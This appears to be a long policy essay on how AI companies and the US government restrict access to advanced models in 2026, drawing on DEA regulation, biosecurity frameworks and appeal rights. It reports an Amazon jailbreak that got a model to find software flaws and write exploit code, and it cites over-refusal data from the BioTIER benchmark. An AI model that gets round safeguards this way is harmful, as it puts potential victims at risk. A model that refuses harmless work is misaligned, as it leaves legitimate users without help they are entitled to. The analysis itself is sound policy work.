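Anthropic adopted a policy of covertly weakening answers and limited work that could help its competitors. It hasn't shown how much of the restriction was necessary for security. A narrower rule might have targeted users connected with hostile governments, but Anthropic often can't identify them, as the resellers described earlier show.

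### Anthropic's own biology laboratory

Anthropic does its own biological research while deciding which other biologists can use its strongest models. In June 2026 it started a programme to develop drugs for diseases the pharmaceutical industry has neglected. In September its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed that it had built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical experiments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

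Access to the restricted model could be an advantage in this work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing molecules that attach tightly to a chosen protein, an early step in making many drugs. Of its 12 designs, 50% worked, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026). Twelve designs is a small sample, but a company limited to a weaker model would understandably want the same help.

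Suppose a small biotechnology company is working on the same rare disease as Anthropic and applies for access to Mythos. Anthropic could delay a possible rival by refusing, or could learn about the company's research from its application and stored conversations if it approves. These opportunities would exist even if everyone involved behaved honestly, and the company couldn't easily tell whether its research plans had stayed with the safety team. The lack of detailed public criteria for biologists in September made a refusal even harder to check.

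Anthropic says that it isn't "competing with pharma and biotech companies" and that the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically". Deutscher suggests that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. Anthropic would then supply some of the companies it vets, but it could still compete with others that license out early discoveries.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but there is no known case of it refusing a biologist for commercial reasons or misusing an applicant's plans. Such abuse is hypothetical, unlike the limits on AI research.

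### The US government steps in

Governments can abuse access controls too, and they have powers that companies lack. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for reviewing new AI models, then used a binding order against Anthropic.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on military contracts. Anthropic challenged this in court, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

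The two sides cooperated over Mythos for a while. The administration approved access for 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

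On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order said that its section on the framework did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

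**The directive.** Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, long before the framework was due. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on an unrelated call with White House officials on 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent didn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but Jassy's call to him set off the dispute.

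The next day the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

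Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 Sol but, at the administration's request, released it to only about 20 customers. The government approved each customer individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). The voluntary framework in the executive order still wasn't ready.

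The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI began releasing GPT‑5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, with the administration's approval. Mythos 5 was then still available only to a limited group of American organisations, according to Quartz (2026).

### Was the danger serious enough?

The administration argued that Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable depended on safeguards to keep those capabilities from the public, and a trusted company had found a way past them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the export controls as a reluctant last step. An official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened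 its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

Officials may also have had unpublished information. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

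Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

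These tests come from the company with the most to lose, but their results agree with Alex Stamos's independent reading of the Amazon research, described earlier. Unless the government had other evidence, the case for an immediate worldwide shutdown was weak.

The directive also didn't fit the stated danger very well. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the directive as written covered a German hospital and not an American hacker. The government may have chosen nationality as the criterion because export law let it act quickly.

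Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users therefore got more false refusals in exchange for protection against a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers almost nothing new.

### Did the government have the authority?

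The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought there was a plausible legal basis for controlling an AI model this way, but noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export controls hadn't traditionally covered foreigners using American software remotely.

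The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The letter applied to all foreign nationals, but the rule it cited is about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter also treated using a model as receiving its technology, although a customer sees only the answers, not the weights or code. The government could reply that a rival with enough answers can copy the model through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an expert could work out some of its code.

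On 23 June a legal technology company sued over the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later.

The decision was harder to judge without a public explanation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* argued that the Commerce Department could have ended speculation about its motives by describing the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models had the same weakness. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or oversight.

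### Security measure or punishment?

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Officials said they had no plans to restrict other models already on the market, because none had reached the level of Mythos. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the directive by praising the Pentagon's earlier decision to expel Anthropic. Sacks, who had called the company "woke", denied any connection between the two disputes.

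OpenAI's treatment two weeks later is a rough comparison. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a better relationship with the administration than Amodei did. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman sat beside Trump, while Amodei sat across the table.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Binding order with civil and criminal penalties | Request that OpenAI accepted |
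| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who could use the model | Nobody, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality | About 20 approved customers |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

OpenAI got gentler treatment, but it had shown the government its plans before launch and agreed to wait. Anthropic's model was already public, and according to Sacks, Amodei had refused to withdraw it. And the complaint had come from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. If punishment had been the only aim, the administration would have had little reason to restrict OpenAI or to lift the controls on Anthropic so soon.

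The evidence establishes that the administration could, within hours, shut down a product used around the world, using a secret letter and a disputed legal theory, but it doesn't establish that the motive was political punishment. Ball, who had also criticised Anthropic, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on the company or an extreme form of concern about national security. Published reasons would have made the motive easier to judge.

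OpenAI accepted the government's request, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it says this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company agreed because it thought a short delay was the best route to a wider release. Altman later described the review as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them.

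Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts, but that the directive didn't meet this standard.

### What the threat can achieve

Companies can respond to a power like this even when the government doesn't use it. When Anthropic's models returned, the company promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of these promises extended existing work, and most could improve safety. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if investors feared that the government might switch off the company's models again.

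That gives officials an advantage in other disputes. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Nothing shows that officials offered to restore Fable in exchange for concessions there, but Anthropic could have considered the risk even if they never mentioned it. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that AI companies may tell the government less about their models if they fear it will use the information against them.

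Foreign customers had even less influence over the decision. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can shut it off. The shutdown gave other countries a reason to develop their own models, and people whom American companies refuse could turn to those models instead.

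The US government may also acquire a financial interest in these decisions. On 9 July, the day GPT‑5.6 Sol became generally available, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a government stake in the company with the administration. If the government bought a stake, it would profit from OpenAI's success while deciding when OpenAI and its competitors could release their models.

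## What would make an access decision fair, and who should make it?

Restricting access is fair only if it protects people from a serious danger at a reasonable cost to those it shuts out. The argument for AI access tiers has four premises:

- Some AI capabilities put other people at serious risk.
- Some users are riskier than others.
- The criteria for access track that difference.
- Restricting access reduces the risk by more than it burdens the people excluded.

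An argument for refusing a particular applicant needs all four to be true of that applicant and the capability they want.

### Testing the premises

The danger may be smaller than it looks, at least in biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI models handle biology questions, describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology. AI models from mid-2025 gave them no statistically significant overall advantage. But so many people in both groups failed to finish the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and AI seemed to help with some individual steps. The models are also well out of date. The premise that AI capabilities are dangerous has to be true only of some of them, and it is much more convincing for planning a whole cyberattack than for explaining how vaccines work.

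Risk doesn't depend only on intentions, so a company can have reason to treat users differently even if it suspects none of them. This matters because people who accept the danger can still object that sorting applicants, nearly all of whom are harmless, treats thousands of people as suspects because of what a few might do. An honest user whose account is easy to steal is riskier than an honest user with a physical security key. A company can also ask people to identify themselves without accusing them of anything, because someone it can trace has more reason to behave.

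The criteria for access are easier to criticise, because a company with lawyers and a compliance office can satisfy almost any checklist, while an equally safe applicant without them can't. Supporters of tiers can reply that a gatekeeper can't know applicants' intentions and has to use imperfect evidence. That is a good reason to accept criteria that only roughly separate risky applicants from safe ones, but it doesn't justify criteria that mainly select for wealth.

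Finally, the restriction has to do more good than harm. Suppose a company refuses everyone in some group. Let *m* be the share of the group who are malicious, *r* the share of their harm that the refusal prevents, *H* the average harm each of them would otherwise do, and *b* the average loss to each harmless person. The refusal does more good than harm only if:

*m* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *m*) × *b*

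Suppose one person in 10,000 is malicious, refusing the whole group access prevents 32% of the harm, and each harmless person loses $1,000 as a result. Refusal would then be justified only if the average malicious user would otherwise do at least about $31 million of damage. Most cybercriminals probably do far less, but an epidemic could do much more.

Now suppose the company checks applicants individually and wrongly refuses only one in 20 of the harmless ones. If the check stops as many malicious applicants as the blanket refusal did, the threshold falls to about $1.6 million. So the danger must be much greater to justify refusing a whole country than checking its residents one by one.

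This calculation leaves out who gains and who loses. It may seem unfair to deny people access to protect others from a danger they didn't create, but the potential victims never agreed to the risk. A company can reduce the loss, for example by giving excluded organisations finished scan results, and its case for restricting access is weaker if it doesn't try.

### Three applicants

Suppose a bug hunter has found dozens of serious flaws but lives in a country that Daybreak doesn't cover. OpenAI says it can't approve such accounts under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. The company may have good reason, if it can't authenticate the country's passports or if sanctions forbid it to do business there. But neither is evidence that this person would misuse the model. Unless the law prevents it, OpenAI could accept other proof of identity, such as confirmation from a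 bug bounty platform that has paid them for years. It should still require a physical security key, which protects an account wherever its owner lives.

A large firm with weak security would find the paperwork easier because it has a registration number, an Enterprise contract and a familiar name, but a thief could take over its accounts. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to their security controls and enforces only some of them itself, so a careless firm might get access. Refusing it direct access would be fair, because its weak security endangers other people and it can afford to fix the problem.

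The firm may still need help, particularly if it runs a power station or a hospital. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the differential-access framework described earlier, lists "low-maturity critical actors" as one of three kinds of defender. An approved security company could run a managed service for the firm, which Anthropic already allows. The firm would then learn about its security flaws without an account that someone could steal.

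The hardest case is a university virologist whose institution won't vouch for her. The right decision depends largely on the reason. If a biosafety committee has read her plans and thinks her laboratory can't do the work safely, that is a strong reason not to approve her. If the university has no such committee, or fears that all its scientists would lose access after one mistake, its refusal is not evidence about her. OpenAI's biology programme doesn't make this distinction, because it approves institutions, not individual scientists. A fairer gatekeeper would ask the university for its reasons. If they had nothing to do with safety, the gatekeeper could instead accept a funder's review of the project or an outside inspection of the laboratory.

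### Risk, wealth and convenience

One way to test an access criterion is to ask whether a rejected applicant would qualify if they became richer but no safer. If so, the criterion at least partly measures wealth.

| Criterion | Connection with risk | What else it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sign-in | Strong, because it makes accounts harder to steal | The price of a physical key, if the company requires one |
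| The owner's permission to test a system | Strong, because it separates a test from a break-in | Very little |
| Photo ID | Moderate, because it makes users traceable | Whether the company can check that country's documents |
| Credit for finding a software flaw | Moderate, because it is evidence of responsible reporting | Skill and free time |
| A business at least a year old | Fairly weak, though it discourages throwaway companies | How established the business is |
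| An Enterprise plan | Weak, though it lets administrators limit access | Ability to pay |
| An institution's approval | Depends on what the institution checked | Its staff, money and fear of blame |
| Country | Weak for most individuals | Legal duties and the company's convenience |

A company could fix some of the unfairness cheaply, for instance by sending free security keys to approved volunteers. Convenience can be a legitimate reason for a rule, because no company can learn to check every country's documents at once. But the company should admit that convenience is the reason, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for evidence that the applicant is dangerous.

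### How to challenge a decision

Even good criteria will produce mistakes. The DEA has to give people much more opportunity to correct them than AI companies do.

Under the U.S. Code, the DEA can revoke a registration for reasons such as a false application, a drug-related felony or the loss of a state licence. Before it refuses, suspends or revokes one, it must send an "order to show cause", which explains its reasons and cites any laws it thinks the person has broken. The person has at least 30 days before they must appear, and can propose a plan to correct the problem. According to the eCFR's *Request for hearing or appearance; waiver; default*, they are entitled to a formal hearing if they request one within 30 days.

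The DEA can suspend someone's registration first and hold the hearing later if it finds a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. Anyone who loses their case has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, though the court must accept the DEA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them (U.S. Code's *Judicial Review*).

| Protection | DEA | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
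|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Written reasons, with the laws at issue | An emailed decision, with no promise of reasons | A notice if a plan or security setting no longer qualifies, but no details of the checks behind a failed verification |
| Time before losing access | At least 30 days, except in emergencies | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |
| Chance to correct the problem | A corrective action plan | A new application after seven days | A new application, or another verification attempt if OpenAI offers one |
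| Independent review | A hearing, then a federal court | None in the programme's rules | None in the programme's rules, and support staff can't override the result |

The DEA's protections are weaker in practice than on paper. In *Hameed v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to overturn the revocation of Haroon Hameed's registration. It said that the DEA's choice of penalty deserved "substantial deference" and that Hameed had identified no law requiring the agency to look for evidence neither side had presented. The court also thought it was enough that the DEA had read his corrective plan and rejected it by letter.

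For a time, the DEA couldn't hold hearings. *Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency had three judges in January 2025, and that the last one was about to retire and had postponed all pending hearings indefinitely. An emergency suspension lasts until the case ends, so a doctor the DEA had suspended without a hearing could do little but wait. The agency had a judge again by June 2026, at least for a case about cannabis.

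Anthropic's rules let it withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Applying again after seven days is much quicker and cheaper than a DEA hearing, but it helps little if the applicant doesn't know what went wrong the first time.

Some Daybreak Blue users had to reapply because of the fault in OpenAI's identity verification described earlier. OpenAI told them "This was our error" but didn't guarantee them approval.

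OpenAI hasn't explained what the fault was. If the fault let people in without proper checks, checking them again was reasonable. But users lost their access first and had to verify their identity again to get it back. Unless OpenAI had reason to suspect particular people, it could have let them keep their access for two weeks while they did this.

The DEA's emergency procedure would suit AI companies better than its standard one. Thirty days' notice would give a malicious user a month to write exploits, and a full explanation could help them avoid detection next time. A company could instead suspend a suspicious user at once, then say within a few days whether the problem was their identity, evidence, account security or use of the model. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from being told, for example, that the company name on an application didn't match the business register.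 A person who hadn't made the original decision should review the suspension.

### Who should decide?

An AI company knows its model best and can react to misuse within minutes. But it may compete with the applicants, and it will hear more about a bad approval than a bad refusal. Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research are a good reason not to leave these decisions entirely to companies.

A government can search criminal records, punish people who lie and let applicants challenge a refusal in court. It can also abuse its power, as critics feared when the Trump administration restricted Fable 5. Government checks can also be lax. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) that the DEA's computer system had approved about 1.5 million registration renewals in three years without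 a person reviewing them. Doctors only had to tick a box to show that they had completed their compulsory addiction training.

The inspector general also checked 300 registered practitioners. All but three had an active state licence, but eight had arrests and periods of probation on their licensing records. The DEA's rules required it to refer all eight for further review, and it had referred only two. The agency had fewer than 700 investigators for more than 1.9 million practitioners. An AI programme would have far fewer users, but a government agency would still need enough staff to check them.

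The **user's institution** knows the laboratory and the project, which is why "Know Your Scientist" gives it so much of the vetting. But it may protect its own reputation or refuse to take any responsibility, as the virologist's university did. Its opinion is useful evidence, but the institution shouldn't have a veto.

An **independent accreditor** would check applicants without selling them a model or employing them. Toh and Jain favour having a national AI safety institute or similar independent body decide how widely to offer an AI system. They argue that companies' own decisions are not independently verified, and that legal thresholds are too crude and slow to change. The same reasoning applies to vetting users. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from outside bodies such as CREST as evidence that a testing firm is competent.

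An accreditor could also check an applicant once on behalf of several companies. That would save honest applicants time, but a single mistake could deny them access at every one of those companies. If applicants pay the accreditor, it has a reason to approve them, as auditors have a reason to please their clients. The accreditor would need public funding or strict outside inspections, and an appeals process.

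The best arrangement would probably divide the work among accreditors, AI companies and governments. Accreditors would verify people against published criteria, using information from their institutions and government record checks. AI companies would monitor use and suspend accounts in an emergency, but an accreditor would review any suspension that lasted more than a few days. Governments would set the legal limits and provide a final appeal. This would take longer to set up than a company's own programme, so in the meantime Anthropic and OpenAI could at least let an outside panel review disputed refusals.

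### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The most detailed proposal for matching checks to risk covers specialised AI tools for biology, such as those that design proteins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts these tools into four risk levels based on how much they could help someone misuse biology. A tool's level may be higher if it was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

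The checks also depend on whether users download the whole model or send requests to a copy on someone else's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can download it | Who can use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
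| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting a tool reduces the checks by one level, because the host can monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place. Hosting also makes the tool easier to use for people who lack powerful computers or programming skills.

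To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with an interest in these tools. To show a reason for access, they also need to prove their identity more firmly, for example on a video call, and provide evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the gatekeeper checks the plans, perhaps by looking at a grant, asking for evidence of institutional support or contacting a colleague who knows the work.

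The framework's other main principle is **equitable access**, meaning anyone with a legitimate use should be able to get a tool, even if their circumstances are unusual. The experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. They suggested flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person judge the evidence rather than relying on automated checks alone.

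The virologist would do much better under this framework. She could use a hosted copy of even the highest-risk tool without a letter from her university, as long as she proved her identity, scientific record and reason for needing it. She might need the university's support to download the tool, but the list of evidence is only guidance, so a grant might be enough.

The framework relies heavily on developers to judge their own tools, and many of them have neither the expertise nor the money for a full risk assessment. Someone also has to pay for hosting and staff. If the US government ran the platform, some foreign scientists might not trust it. One interviewee said others might withhold their names for fear that their research could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

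### What BioTIER and MAIAM add

The framework rates whole tools, but a general chatbot can answer both harmless and dangerous questions. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts individual questions instead. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three sets. The first covers a very narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, the second dual-use research, and the third ordinary biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects.

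Marshall and colleagues then gave the questions to 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the catastrophic and dual-use questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek‑V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky questions. Reporting the answer rate on harmless questions alongside the refusal rate on risky ones discourages companies from making a model look safe by having it refuse everything, which helps with equitable access.

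Marshall and colleagues' access rules are less compatible with Carter and Butchello's. Marshall and colleagues would remove the catastrophic material from training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. Carter and Butchello would let a scientist with a suitable project use even the highest-risk tools. BioTIER's approach is safer, but a vaccine developer could not get the removed material from the model at any tier. Marshall and colleagues would also limit dual-use answers to verified scientists "with institutional oversight", which would exclude the virologist.

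The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) covers all kinds of AI. Toh and Jain propose one tier for learning, one for research and development, and one for the most advanced or consequential systems. They assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. Each assessment gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest result decides:

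*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A company therefore can't put a frontier model in the lowest tier by calling it a tutor. But the rule can also be too strict. A modest program for running a water plant could end up in the top tier because of its field, even if it would be no help to an attacker. A student who wanted to study the program might then be unable to get access, because the top tier is for vetted organisations. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the top tier concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would offset this with a broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers, but these measures do less for people without an institution than Carter and Butchello's flexible checks.

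### When to loosen a tier

A restriction can outlast the danger that justified it. The DEA proposed moving cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III in May 2024. A procedural appeal halted the first hearings, and in April 2026 the government cancelled them and started again. It moved medical cannabis by a separate order, but the hearing on other cannabis was not due to begin until 29 June 2026, according to the DEA's *Preliminary Order* (2026).

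The government had to prove its case for loosening the rules on cannabis. All seven outside parties admitted to the hearing opposed the change (Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Names 7 Anti-Rescheduling Parties for Cannabis Hearing*). The DEA's rules allow only those the proposal would harm to participate, so opponents can take part more easily than patients who would benefit.

A process like this would be far too slow for AI, where a rival may match a restricted model within months. Each restriction should instead expire after perhaps six months unless the gatekeeper publishes evidence for renewing it. For capabilities that could help someone start an epidemic, the restriction should stay in force during the review, because a mistake could be impossible to undo.

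Several kinds of evidence should count in favour of loosening a tier:

- An open-weight model can do the restricted work about as well.
- Classifiers have become precise enough to block the dangerous requests without blocking the rest.
- Defenders have repaired most of the flaws that justified giving them a head start.
- Close monitoring has found very little misuse among approved users.

The clearest reason to reconsider a restriction is the release of an open-weight model with the same capability, because refusing people something they can download prevents little misuse. MAIAM does not account for this. Its formula for how widely to offer a system depends only on that system's own risks and safeguards, so a model could stay in the most restricted tier even after an equally capable one became freely downloadable.

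Showing that two models are equally capable takes care. BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether its answers are right, so a model that answers everything may still be wrong often. Small tests can also mislead. If a restricted model completes 34 of 50 tasks and an open-weight model completes 30, the gap could easily be chance, but that doesn't prove the models are equal. The same percentage-point gap across 1,000 tasks would be strong evidence of a real difference.

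A rival's permissive model should count for less in an access decision if the rival hosts it, because the rival can still tighten its safeguards. Between May and early July 2026, the share of risky BioTIER questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. A company that had loosened its own rules because of the May result would have copied a weakness that had shrunk by July. Marshall and colleagues want all developers to adopt a shared minimum standard, so that attackers can't pick the most permissive model. That is a better response to a careless competitor than loosening, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

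A hosted model may be easier to use than an equally capable open-weight one, so opening the hosted model to everyone could help some people who couldn't run their own copy. A company could open the capability to verified individuals first, watch for misuse for a few months, and then extend it to the general tier. If misuse rose, the company could restore the restriction, as long as it hadn't released the weights.
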